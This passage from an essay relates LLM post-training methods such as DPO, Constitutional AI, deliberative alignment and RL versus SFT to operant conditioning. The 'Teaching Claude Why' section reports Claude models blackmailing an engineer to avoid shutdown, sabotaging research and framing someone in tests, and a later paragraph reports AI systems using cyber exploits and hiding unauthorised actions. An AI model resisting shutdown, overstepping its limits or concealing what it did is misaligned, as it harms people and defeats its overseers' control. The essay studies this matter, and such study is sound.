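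Later papers also find that DPO can lower the probability of the preferred response, but they don't agree on a fix. *ACPO* (2026) reports that in models that handle both images and text, the implicit reward of the preferred response rises briefly under DPO and then steadily declines. It proposes holding that reward steady and directing most of the optimization pressure at the rejected response. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) looks for other measures of distance from the reference model that would keep both probabilities from falling toward zero. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) favors small weight changes that raise the probability of the preferred response and lower that of the rejected one.

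*Suan* (2026) calls displacement a structural artifact of the gradient that most methods in DPO's family share. This is compatible with attributing displacement to similar pairs, because a loss that depends only on the margin permits displacement, and the similarity of the pair largely determines whether it happens. Razin and colleagues also note that DPO has often improved models' general ability to follow instructions, so much of the displacement in practice may be benign.

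### Sampling fresh pairs

Developers can put the response back. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, describe a loop now known as online DPO:

1. The current model writes two responses to a prompt.
2. A second language model, acting as the judge, picks the better one.
3. The DPO update trains the current model on that pair, and the loop starts again.

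The consequence now depends on what the model has just written, and changing the judge's standard changes the model's behavior. When Guo and colleagues told the judge to prefer shorter responses, the average length fell from about 120 tokens to about 40, and quality stayed above that of the initial SFT model.

The arithmetic moves toward RLHF as well. Suppose the model in the three-response example samples pairs from itself, and the judge chooses as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. The average first updates are then:

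| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | −0.245 | +0.163 | +0.083 |
| Online DPO | −0.108 | +0.075 | +0.032 |

Online DPO's changes are a little under half the size of the policy gradient's and in nearly the same proportions. For small differences in reward, they would be exactly half. Online DPO also shares the policy gradient's weakness, since C appears in only about one pair in ten. Shi and colleagues prove more generally that, with a suitable way of sampling pairs, online DPO approximately follows RLHF's penalized objective. The approximation gets worse when rewards are large or the model's implicit rewards are far off.

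Sampling from the learner isn't enough by itself to make a method resemble operant reinforcement, however. In a method called SPIN, the preferred response is always a supplied example and the rejected one is always the model's own. Swamy and colleagues prove that a simple version of SPIN has the same average update as SFT. The model's response is rejected whatever the model wrote, so the consequence isn't contingent on the response, and on average it teaches nothing beyond what the supplied example does.

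Many developers compromise between fixed pairs and a full loop, because consulting a judge throughout training is expensive. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) has the model write a batch of pairs before training and mixes them with pairs from other sources. Lambert says that "on-policy" preference data often just means data from the same family of models. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* describes weighted preference optimization, which keeps the fixed dataset but gives more weight to pairs that the current model might plausibly have written. This imitates some effects of sampling, although the model still generates no responses.

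In a full loop, unlike in RLHF with a fixed reward model, whether training strengthens a response depends on which response it is compared with, and the model generates both. B wins most of its comparisons while the model mostly writes A, but loses most of them once the model mostly writes C. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) examines loops in which the latest model also influences the next reference model. If preferences run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, aggressive updates on the model's own samples can make it swing between responses indefinitely. If preferences are consistent, the same settings can make it give a few top responses almost all the time. The analysis centers on a close relative of DPO, but Chen and colleagues found similar behavior in DPO itself, and they identify milder settings under which the loop is certain to settle down.

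## Constitution-based self-critique: rules or consequences

The judge in online DPO is a language model, so developers have to tell it what to look for. Anthropic had already built a training method, Constitutional AI, around such instructions in 2022. Its self-critique phase uses no reward, and its comparison phase is RLHF with an AI in place of some of the human raters. Because the phases are separate, we can ask whether a model can learn from a rule, as people do, or only from examples and consequences.

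### The 2022 method

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a harmless assistant without collecting human labels for harm. Their earlier models often dodged sensitive questions because raters had rewarded evasive answers. They wrote 16 principles for each phase of training, and they admit the choice was ad hoc.

Phase one starts with a model that RLHF has trained only to be helpful, and it goes as follows:

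1. The model answers a prompt that someone wrote to provoke harm. Asked for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, for example, it recommends an app.
2. The developers pick a principle at random and ask the model to criticize its answer accordingly. The model writes that hacking invades the neighbor's privacy and may be illegal.
3. They ask for a rewrite, and the model now advises against hacking.
4. After four rounds of this, they attach the rewritten answers to the original prompt, drop the critiques and principles, and use the result for SFT of a pretrained model.

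Bai and colleagues did this for 182,831 prompts, about three-quarters of them written by a model. They mixed in helpful answers to ordinary prompts to keep the fine-tuned model useful.

In phase two, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate model, the judge, compares them using a randomly chosen principle, such as preferring the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The probability the judge assigns to each answer becomes the label. Bai and colleagues combined these labels with 135,296 comparisons in which people chose the more helpful answer, trained a reward model on the mixture and ran the same reinforcement learning as in RLHF.

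Crowdworkers then chatted with pairs of models and picked the better reply. After phase one, the model was less harmful than an RLHF model trained only to be helpful, but more harmful than a second RLHF model trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. After phase two, it was less harmful than either and almost never evasive. The comparison somewhat favored the new method, because Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers to prefer answers that explained an objection over answers that dodged the question, while the second RLHF model had learned from older labels that probably rewarded dodging.

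### Where the consequence is

Phase two is operant in form, just as RLHF is, because the score depends on an answer that the model has just written.

Training on the score also produced behavior that nobody wanted. When Bai and colleagues trained the model for too long, it added stock reassurance to its replies to most harmful prompts. Asked whether white people are superior to other races, it firmly said no, then added, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." A person applying the principles would have little reason to add this reassurance.

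The judge's confidence also affected training. When the judge reasoned step by step before choosing, it became almost certain of every choice, and the trained model gave more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues got better results by limiting the judge's probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 99 percent preference implies a reward difference of about 4.6 between the two answers, while a 60 percent preference implies about 0.4. Thorndike's claim that greater satisfaction produces a greater change would similarly predict that a more confident judge changes the model more.

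The model's critique of its answer in phase one changes the next answer only by being part of the model's input. It resembles punishment but does not change the weights. Fine-tuning then makes every rewritten answer more probable, whatever its quality, so the strengthening is not contingent on what the model wrote. Bai and colleagues trained on the rewrites from all four rounds, so training would have strengthened a rewrite even if it had made the answer worse.

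A developer could add a consequence by training only on rewrites that pass a test, which acts as a crude reward of 1 or 0. Several later versions of the method do this.

### Taking the principle away

In phase one of the three-response example, suppose that adding the principle "explain why your answer is right" to the prompt raises the probability of the best answer, C, from 0.05 to 0.60. Developers collect answers generated with the principle in the prompt, then fine-tune the model to give those answers without it. The SFT update is the target minus the probability, and the targets are now the model's own probabilities under the principle.

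| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability with the bare question | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Probability with the principle | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Average change in score | −0.60 | +0.05 | +0.55 |
| Probability after one step, bare question | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

The model learns only from the difference between its answers with the principle in the prompt and its answers without it. If the developers had left the principle in the prompt, the targets would have equaled the model's probabilities and the average update would have been zero.

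With more training steps, the model learns to answer the question alone as it did when shown the principle, but it goes no further. It would still give A one time in ten, because nothing in phase one treats A as worse than C.

Phase two can then raise C's score much faster. Starting from the original probabilities, the average policy-gradient step raised C's score by 0.08 and B's by 0.16. Starting from 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60, the average reward is 1.5, so the same step raises C's score by 0.30 and lowers B's by 0.15. Bai and colleagues describe a similar purpose for phase one, which is to shift the model's answers so that reinforcement learning needs less exploration. A trainer who wants to reward a rare behavior has the same problem of waiting for it to occur.

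### Prompting and fading

Behavior analysts often solve that problem with a prompt, an extra cue that already produces the right response. A teacher shows a child a written word and says it aloud, the child repeats it, and the teacher praises the child. Over later trials the teacher whispers the word, then says only its first sound, then says nothing. Control of the response passes from the teacher's voice to the written word. Gradually removing a prompt is called fading.

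The psychologist Herbert Terrace showed in 1963 that gradual change matters. He taught pigeons to peck a red key and not a green one. He then put a vertical line on the red key and a horizontal line on the green one, and slowly dimmed the colors until only the lines remained. These birds learned to choose by the lines with almost no errors, while birds he switched abruptly from colors to lines made many.

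Phase one transfers control from the principle to the bare question, much as fading transfers control of a pigeon's pecking from one cue to another, but the developers remove the prompt all at once. They can do this because supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the revised response under the bare question whether or not the model would have produced it there. A pigeon has to peck correctly at each stage before the experimenter can reward it with food. The model in phase one receives no reward, so the analogy fits the change of cue but not what produces the change.

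Fading is known to fail when the learner attaches the response to the wrong part of the situation. The same can happen to a model, and this is the main weakness of training on principles.

### Behavior that follows a rule

In a 1966 essay on problem solving, Skinner compared a baseball outfielder with the commander of a ship sent to recover a satellite. Both have to reach the place where something will fall. Years of catches and misses have shaped how the outfielder runs, and he may be unable to say how he does it, while the commander follows calculations. Skinner called the first kind of behavior contingency-shaped and the second rule-governed. For him, a rule was a stimulus that describes a contingency, so that people can act well without having experienced the consequences themselves.

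Skinner thought the law of effect also applies to rules. People follow advice because following advice has had good results before. The same is true of Constitutional AI. A model straight from pretraining might respond to an instruction by writing more instructions. Bai and colleagues began with a model that RLHF had already trained to be helpful, so phase one relies on the consequences from that earlier training and adds none of its own.

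Rule-governed behavior in people also tends to adapt slowly when its consequences change. In laboratory experiments from the 1970s and 1980s, people who had been told how to press a button for points often kept pressing the same way after the experimenters changed what earned points. People whose pressing the experimenters had shaped by reward tended to adjust sooner.

A written principle affects a language model as all text does, by changing the model's probabilities. Whether it also works as a rule depends on how closely the model's behavior tracks what the principle says. A formal letterhead makes formal prose more likely, but nobody would say that the writer is obeying the letterhead. If a principle works as a rule, changing its content should change the behavior to match, including in situations that no training example covered.

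In Bai and colleagues' 2022 experiments, using more principles made no significant difference to harmlessness scores. Asking for a critique before the rewrite made no noticeable difference in large models either, and the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. This suggests that the model didn't improve its answers by carefully checking them against a standard. A general nudge away from harm may have been enough. But many of the 16 principles said much the same thing, so varying their number could hardly have shown whether the wording mattered. In phase two, Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage preachy or accusatory answers, and the model's behavior seemed to improve, though they judged this only by reading samples.

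*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) offers a better test. A model spec is a document in which developers describe how they want a model to behave. After pretraining, Li and colleagues trained models on synthetic documents discussing a spec, then did the usual alignment fine-tuning. Two models that received identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which spec the documents discussed, so the documents must have determined how the models extended the fine-tuning examples to new cases.

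A rule should do that, but so would a description of a character. A model that has read many documents about an assistant with certain values may simply predict that the assistant will act on them. Telling the two apart would require a document where they would lead to different behavior, such as one in which the assistant is under a rule but usually breaks it.

### Deliberative alignment

A rule that nobody can see at the moment of action can still govern behavior if the learner recalls it. In December 2024, OpenAI published deliberative alignment, a method for teaching its o1 reasoning models to do this with safety policies. A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before it answers. Training has two stages:

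1. Developers give a reasoning model with no safety training a prompt together with the relevant policies. It writes reasoning that refers to the policies, then an answer. A judge model that also has the policies scores the results, and the developers keep the good ones, delete the policies from the prompt and use SFT on the reasoning and the answer.
2. In reinforcement learning, the model answers new prompts without the policies, and a judge that does have them scores each answer.

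Like phase one of Constitutional AI, the SFT stage removes a cue. But the remaining text includes the model's reasoning about the policy, so the model learns to produce the cue itself. A person who mutters "righty tighty, lefty loosey" before turning a screw does something similar, and Skinner's 1966 essay was largely about people who solve problems by creating stimuli and then responding to them. Of these methods, this one comes closest to rule-governed behavior.

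Both stages involve consequences, since the judge selects samples for the fine-tuning set and later supplies the reward. In the second stage, OpenAI hid the reasoning from the judge to avoid rewarding reasoning that merely looks good. OpenAI reported that the o1 models were harder to trick into giving harmful answers than earlier models and refused fewer harmless requests.

A model that recites a policy may still be acting from habit, because the recital might come before the answer but have little influence on it. To show that the words matter, researchers have to vary them while keeping the act the same.

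### Teaching reasons

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) came close to doing this in *Teaching Claude Why*. They were trying to stop Anthropic's Claude 4 models from blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, which the models sometimes did in a fictional test. They measured the average rate of bad behavior across three such tests, which gave the model an incentive to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 22 percent.

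They first used SFT on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant faced similar temptations and, according to a judge model, resisted them. Then they generated new transcripts with an extra instruction in the prompt, such as one describing the assistant as deeply opposed to deception, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant also resisted in these transcripts, but was more likely to discuss its ethics and values.

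| Training data | Size in tokens | Rate of misaligned behavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Assistant resists temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Assistant resists and gives ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Same, more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Assistant advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The first two datasets showed the same act. If training strengthened only the act, they should have worked about equally well. One explanation is that a model writes its reasons before its decision, and each token affects the ones that follow. Suppose a model behaves well 95 percent of the time after writing out ethical reasons and 70 percent of the time otherwise. If it writes out reasons one time in ten, it behaves well 72.5 percent of the time. Training it to write out reasons nine times in ten raises that to 92.5 percent, even if neither of the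 original rates changes.

The advice data had an even more surprising effect. In these conversations the user faced the dilemma and Claude only had to give good advice, yet Claude's own behavior improved as much as it did with 28 times as much data that closely resembled the test. Claude also did better on a separate, broader audit, where training on test-like cases had brought little improvement. The content of the principles therefore seems to have carried over to a different role and a different kind of task, which a narrow habit would not do.

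Claude produced the advice data by a procedure much like phase one. It wrote an answer, reread the conversation alongside the relevant section of Anthropic's constitution, and rewrote the answer to fit that section. Without the rewrite, the rate of misaligned behavior was 19 percent, barely better than with no training. This is consistent with the 2022 finding about critiques, because both groups in that experiment got a rewrite, one after a critique and one without.

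The rewritten answers may have been better in several ways at once, so the experiment can't show that the reasons alone made the difference. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work.

In one variation, which bears on the worked example, they trained the model on well-behaved answers preceded by a prompt telling it to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. This reduced misaligned behavior further. The SFT correction is largest where the supplied answer is least likely. Removing a helpful cue therefore increases the correction, and adding a ruthless prompt increases it further by making a good answer even less likely.

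### Rules or expectations about a character

Other results in *Teaching Claude Why* suggest that training on text works by changing the model's predictions about the character it is playing. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a sabotage test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, though the stories did not mention blackmail or anything like the test. A story about a kind robot makes kindness a more likely next step when the main character is an AI, even though it gives no instruction.

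Further reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness did not erase these gains. The models that could best recall the constitution also tended to blackmail less, so they hadn't merely memorized it. But they gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and when asked what they themselves believe. This gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. It suggests that the models had learned the constitution without quite adopting it, like an employee who can state the company's code of conduct but gives a different answer when asked for a personal opinion.

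Both ideas are probably partly right. Stories shift what the model predicts an AI will do, and written reasons guide its behavior in new cases. Neither effect requires rewarding the behavior in question, so it would be misleading to describe this part of the training as operant conditioning.

### How far the principles carry

Developers now rely on written principles much more than they did in 2022. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss Anthropic's current constitution, which is about 20,000 words long and which the company uses in both supervised and reinforcement learning. Anthropic warns in *Claude's Constitution* that Claude's behavior may not always match the document.

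OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. The company is exploring training methods meant to teach models why the principles matter, which is close to what Kutasov and colleagues tried.

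The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the new values are still rules for action, whereas Claude's constitution emphasizes character. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. If he is right, this is a serious problem for training as well as for readers, because an easy example fits many rules, as the coin in CoinRun did, and a model trained on it may learn the wrong one.

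Lindsey (December 2026) was less hopeful in *Interpretability team priorities update*, written on behalf of the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is a summary judgment, not an experiment, but it comes from a team that investigates Claude's failures, and it is seven months newer than the results in *Teaching Claude Why*.

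The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on cases like the test could improve behavior on the test and little else. They traced the original blackmail problem to similarly narrow training. Nearly all of Claude 4's harmlessness training had taken place in ordinary chats, and the good behavior did not carry over when the model had tools and a job to do. When they added tool descriptions to the chat prompts, the model improved faster on the blackmail and sabotage tests, even though the tools were of no use in those chats. A dog that sits in the park but not at home has the same problem, and more varied training helps in both cases.

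But their success may be narrow too. They tested mostly small and mid-sized models on a limited set of scenarios, and they say their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat in training environments that reward cheating. Anthropic has used the methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, yet Lindsey lists recent cases in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real people and systems with cyber exploits, or tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

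## Does it matter who produced the trained response?

In RLHF, the model in training writes the response. In SFT and ordinary DPO, a person, another model or an earlier version of the same model writes it. Zhao and colleagues sort post-training methods by this difference first, before the type of feedback or the form of the loss. Anyone who calls RLHF operant should agree with that ordering, because a consequence can't reinforce an act that the learner hasn't performed. Someone who sees training as associative learning can reply that the gradient for a given text is the same whoever wrote it, so authorship matters only if it changes the final model. Experiments suggest that it often does, though training on the model's own responses doesn't always work better.

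### Learning from one's own mistakes

A language model continues from whatever it has already written, including its errors. If a model solves a problem in ten steps and gets each step right 95 percent of the time, about four attempts in ten will contain a mistake (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). Supplied solutions are usually correct throughout, so SFT almost never trains the model on what to do after a wrong step. When the model trains on its own attempts, many contain a mistake, and those that recover score higher than those that don't.

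Zhao and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between the text a model sees in training and the text it later has to continue. The problem predates chatbots, and an earlier remedy, DAgger, lets the learner act and has an expert label the situations the learner reaches.

On-policy training, which uses fresh samples from the model, also creates a feedback loop, because each update changes what the model writes next and therefore which responses can be rewarded. Training on a fixed dataset has no such loop, because the responses stay the same as the model changes. The loop matters for safety because an unwanted behavior that happens to score well can become more common with each round of training, even if nobody put an example of it in the data.

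### Waiting for the behavior to appear

Reinforcement can't strengthen a behavior that never occurs. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows this for GRPO when the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If every response in a group is wrong, none of them differs from the group's average, so the problem has no effect on the weights. This happens most often on the problems the model most needs to learn from. If the model succeeds once in a hundred tries, a group of eight responses will all be wrong 92 percent of the time.

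Animal trainers have the same difficulty with a rat that has never pressed a lever, and they solve it by shaping, or successive approximation. The trainer first gives food when the rat turns toward the lever, then only when it comes close, then only when it touches the lever, and finally only for a full press. The rat produces every response itself, and reinforcing each one makes the next more likely. For a language model, the nearest equivalents are partial credit and a sequence of problems that starts with ones it can sometimes solve.

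### Reinforcement learning against supervised fine-tuning

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) made the best-known comparison in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. After some initial SFT, they continued training Llama-3.2-Vision-11B with either more SFT or PPO, using equal amounts of computation. In one task, the model had to combine the numbers on four playing cards into an equation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt stated the rule each time. In the other task, the model followed directions through city streets, choosing among compass directions in training and among turns such as "left" and "slightly right" in the test. The table shows how the models did under the changed rules.

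| Task | Before | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, as images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

(The card rows give the share of games solved, and the navigation rows give the share of steps chosen correctly.)

SFT hurt performance much more than reinforcement learning helped it, since reinforcement learning gained only about three points in the card game. The gap between the two methods was wider when the pictures changed but the rules stayed the same. On cards of a color absent from training, reinforcement learning raised success from 23.6 to 41.2 percent, while SFT lowered it to 13.7 percent.

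This comparison changes several things, though. The model trained by reinforcement learning wrote its own responses, but it also received rewards and could revise its responses after reading a checker's comments. The revising seems to matter a lot. Reinforcement learning improved performance under the new card rule by 5.99 points when Chu and colleagues allowed ten attempts, but by only 0.48 points when they allowed one.

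They also found two cases in which reinforcement learning failed. Without the initial SFT, the model rambled so badly that the checker could not find an answer to reward. After too much SFT, the model kept applying the training rule, and reinforcement learning could not restore its performance on the new rule. Both cases fit the operant picture, since the useful behavior either had not yet appeared or had nearly vanished.

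Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, came closer to isolating authorship. They trained dozens of versions of a small model with SFT and with GRPO, on math, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and then measured how much each version had lost on unrelated benchmarks. (They ran a similar test on a simulated robot.) At the same level of skill on the new task, the SFT models had forgotten much more. GRPO differs from SFT both in using the model's own responses and in pushing down wrong answers, so Shenfeld and colleagues tried all four combinations on the chemistry task:

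| | Raises right answers only | Also lowers wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own responses | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | GRPO |
| Responses from elsewhere | SFT | SimPO, a relative of DPO |

The two methods in the top row behaved alike, as did the two in the bottom row. Punishing wrong answers made little difference, which contradicts another group's finding that negative examples were responsible for the same effect. The result is also good evidence that authorship matters by itself, because REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 amounts to SFT on the model's own correct answers.

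Their explanation is that, among all the ways to do the new task well, a model that trains on its own responses tends to settle on one close to its original behavior. In the three-response example, suppose both B and C count as correct. The nearest model that is always correct keeps B and C in their original ratio, which gives them probabilities of 0.83 and 0.17. Its KL divergence from the starting model, the same measure that RLHF uses as a penalty, is 1.2. SFT on C alone moves toward a model with a divergence of 3.0. In a small network where Shenfeld and colleagues could test many candidate measures, the divergence on the new task predicted forgetting almost perfectly, unlike the size of the change in the weights.

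If forgetting depends on how far training moves a model from its original behavior, a developer should be able to reduce it without having the model write anything. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this in the small network by finding the correct labels closest to the model's original behavior. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on answers written by a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning matched the reinforcement learning results. So the associationist reply is partly right. The gradient doesn't depend on who wrote the text, and a model's own responses are useful mainly because they are an easy way to get text close to what it already does.

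*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) similarly treats the gap as largely a matter of data and tries to close it by filtering the SFT examples. It also notes that SFT on a strong model's answers has matched or beaten reinforcement learning in some settings.

### PPO against DPO

DPO falls between these methods because it learns from comparisons, but usually from fixed pairs of responses. In 2024 DPO did well on many academic leaderboards, while ChatGPT and Claude relied on PPO. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that carefully tuned PPO beat DPO on every benchmark they tried, from dialogue to programming contests.

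They also proved that DPO allows every solution PPO can reach and some that PPO can't. In one example, the reference model splits its answers between two responses and never gives a third, and the only training pair prefers the first response to the second. DPO's loss is then just as low for a model that gives the first response 10 percent of the time and the third 90 percent as for one that always gives the first. PPO rules out the first of these models because its penalty for departing from the reference model is computed on responses the trained model itself produces. In a toy problem with eight possible responses, DPO raised the probability of a response that appeared in no training pair from 0.11 to 0.23.

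PPO and DPO differ in their losses as well as in who writes the responses, so comparing them doesn't settle the matter. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used the same loss, a close relative of DPO's, to train on either fixed pairs or fresh samples from the model. A preference model trained on the same fixed pairs judged the fresh samples, so the online version had no extra human information. When they compared models that had moved equally far from their starting point, the online version generally did better on all four datasets, even though they had tuned only the offline one.

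Wider coverage of responses and higher-quality responses didn't account for the gap, and larger models didn't close it. The offline version did improve when its fixed pairs resembled the starting model's own responses, which fits the explanation based on distance.

Their strangest finding was that the offline models became better at picking the preferred response from a pair but worse at writing one, while the online models showed the reverse. If DPO on fixed pairs resembles discrimination training in which the pigeon never pecks, this is about what we would expect, because the model learns which response is better but gets little practice producing one.

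Later work complicates the advice to sample fresh pairs. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) points out that the order of training matters, because a model that trains on its own pairs first and outside pairs afterward still ends up learning from unfamiliar text. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports that when a weak model supplied the preference labels for a stronger one, a variant of DPO did consistently better on fixed pairs, which resembled what the weak model had learned to judge. Fresh samples are unfamiliar to the judge, just as outside pairs are unfamiliar to the model being trained. An animal trainer rarely has this problem, because a lever press is as easy to recognize on the thousandth trial as on the first.

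### Can reward take a model past its starting point?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 is closer to measuring which problems the model can solve at all.

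Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. If a model solves one test problem 20 percent of the time and another 2 percent of the time, its average pass@1 is 11 percent and its average pass@256 is nearly 100 percent. If training raises the first rate to 90 percent and lowers the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 45 percent while pass@256 falls to 50 percent.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in math, programming and visual reasoning, with open models of up to 32 billion weights. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better with few attempts, but the original models passed them when both had dozens or hundreds. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 kept falling. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the original models' success. Yue and colleagues found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of the 25 very hard grade-school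 problems that one original model solved.

A model that had instead learned from a stronger model's written reasoning beat its original version however many attempts were allowed. This suggests that supplied responses, unlike reward, can bring in behavior from outside the model.

The three-response example shows how reward can narrow a model's range of responses. If B and C are again correct and each earns a reward of 1, sufficiently small exact policy-gradient steps don't preserve their original ratio of five to one. B is more common, so its score rises faster. By the time the model is right 99 percent of the time, it gives B about 97 percent of the time, and C has fallen from 5 percent to less than 2 percent. This is compatible with Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning stays close to the starting model, because dropping a rare response barely affects the KL divergence.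 A model that gives only B has a divergence of 1.39, compared with 1.20 for the closest correct model. But C may be the only response that works on some harder problem.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, describe the limit mathematically and call it the base model barrier. They study a simplified language model in which training changes only the last layer and each prompt has one correct response. If the starting model gives that response with a reasonable probability, a policy gradient can make it nearly certain with close to the fewest rewards any method could need. If the starting model does little better than chance, the number of rewards needed can grow exponentially with the length of the response.

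Rewarding each token keeps the number of tries needed from growing exponentially with the length of the answer. Suppose the answer has ten tokens with ten options for each. Blind guessing gets the whole answer right about once in ten billion tries. If a checker confirms each token as the model writes it, the model needs about ten tries per token, or a hundred in all. This is more or less shaping, which works so well because the trainer replaces one very unlikely success with a series of fairly likely ones. But it requires a checker that can recognize a good partial answer.

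Cai and colleagues tried to move the limit in practice. Before each of three rounds of reinforcement learning, they sampled 256 answers to each problem to see which ones the model could barely solve or couldn't solve. They did a little SFT on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of those, and then ran GRPO on problems chosen to suit the model's current level. Averaged over five models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The original models had failed 538 problems within 256 attempts, and the new ones solved 226 of those. (They also failed 38 that the originals had solved.)

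This is only partly shaping. The staged problems resemble successive approximation, but the teacher supplies the solutions, and the comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't separate the effect of the staging from the effect of the supplied solutions.

The same experiments also cast doubt on Yue and colleagues' more general claim. For one of the five models, Qwen3-8B, ordinary reinforcement learning raised pass@256 on all three tests, including from 12.2 to 36.7 percent on one set of competition problems. Other researchers have reported gains from longer, carefully controlled training. The starting model probably limits reinforcement learning less strictly than "bounded by" suggests. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so no response is impossible, and whether a response counts as new depends on how many times the researcher samples the model.

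The theoretical results disagree more sharply. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's positive result applies to responses that the starting model already gives fairly often, but the coverage collapse that Huang and colleagues proved occurs with such responses too. In the case they constructed, REINFORCE stalls even though drawing a few samples from the starting model and keeping the best one would solve the problem.

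The two proofs are consistent because they make different assumptions. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's guarantee applies when the policy that generates the samples never lets the right answer become too rare. Under coverage collapse, a learner that trains on its own samples violates that condition. SFT on the highest-scoring responses from the original model avoids the collapse because the original model never changes. Old responses therefore work better than fresh ones here. The collapse comes from the learner training on its own samples, which is also what makes on-policy training look operant.

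Resetting the reference model to the latest version lets developers keep sampling from the learner. If each round of training comes close enough to its target, then for most prompts, every version of the model gives a best response at least half as often as the original did. Practitioners may have found a similar approach useful before there was theory to support it. In 2024, Xu and colleagues found that a reference model that gradually follows the one in training was among the settings important for making PPO beat DPO.

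### A teacher without a reward

The experiments so far mostly pair the model's own responses with a reward. On-policy distillation keeps the responses and drops the reward. Distillation means training one model, the student, to match another, the teacher. Zhao and colleagues classify it as off-policy when the teacher's guidance applies to supplied text and on-policy when it applies to text the student wrote. The on-policy form works like this:

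1. The student writes a response to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the response and, at every position, computes its own probabilities for the next token.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities at each position toward the teacher's.

Nobody grades the student's response. Suppose that at some position the student gives three tokens, A, B and C, probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the teacher gives them 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60, as in the example of the model that learned to answer without its principle. With the same loss as SFT, the tokens' scores again change by −0.60, +0.05 and +0.55, whichever token the student wrote. The correction isn't contingent on the student's choice, so this is on-policy training without operant conditioning.

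The student's choice still matters because it determines which position comes next. If the student writes A, the teacher's next correction is about how to continue after A, and a supplied answer might never have included A. Similarly, a learner driver's steering affects which situations come up, but an instructor who calls out the right move at every moment does so whether or not the learner has driven well.

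This arrangement also avoids the wait that slows reinforcement learning. C's score rises by 0.55 at once, although the student would have written C only one time in twenty. A group of eight failures, which produces no update under GRPO, still yields a correction for every token. On Shenfeld and colleagues' account, however, a student that writes its own text would not necessarily forget less. If the teacher behaves very differently from the student, the student must change a lot to match it, and the size of the change is what predicted forgetting.

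On-policy distillation is harder to classify when developers measure the gap between the two models by averaging over the student's probabilities instead of the teacher's. The update then has the form of a policy gradient in which each token gets a "reward" of log(teacher's probability / student's probability). A would get −1.95, B +0.18 and C +2.48, and the average changes in score would be −0.53, +0.34 and +0.18. Training can estimate these averages or compute them directly, and the student writes the text in both cases. If training estimates them from the tokens the student happens to write, the consequence depends on which token the student chose, and the method looks operant. If it computes them from the two sets of probabilities, the result is the same on average, but no single choice has a consequence.

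## Does credit assignment work as it does in animals?

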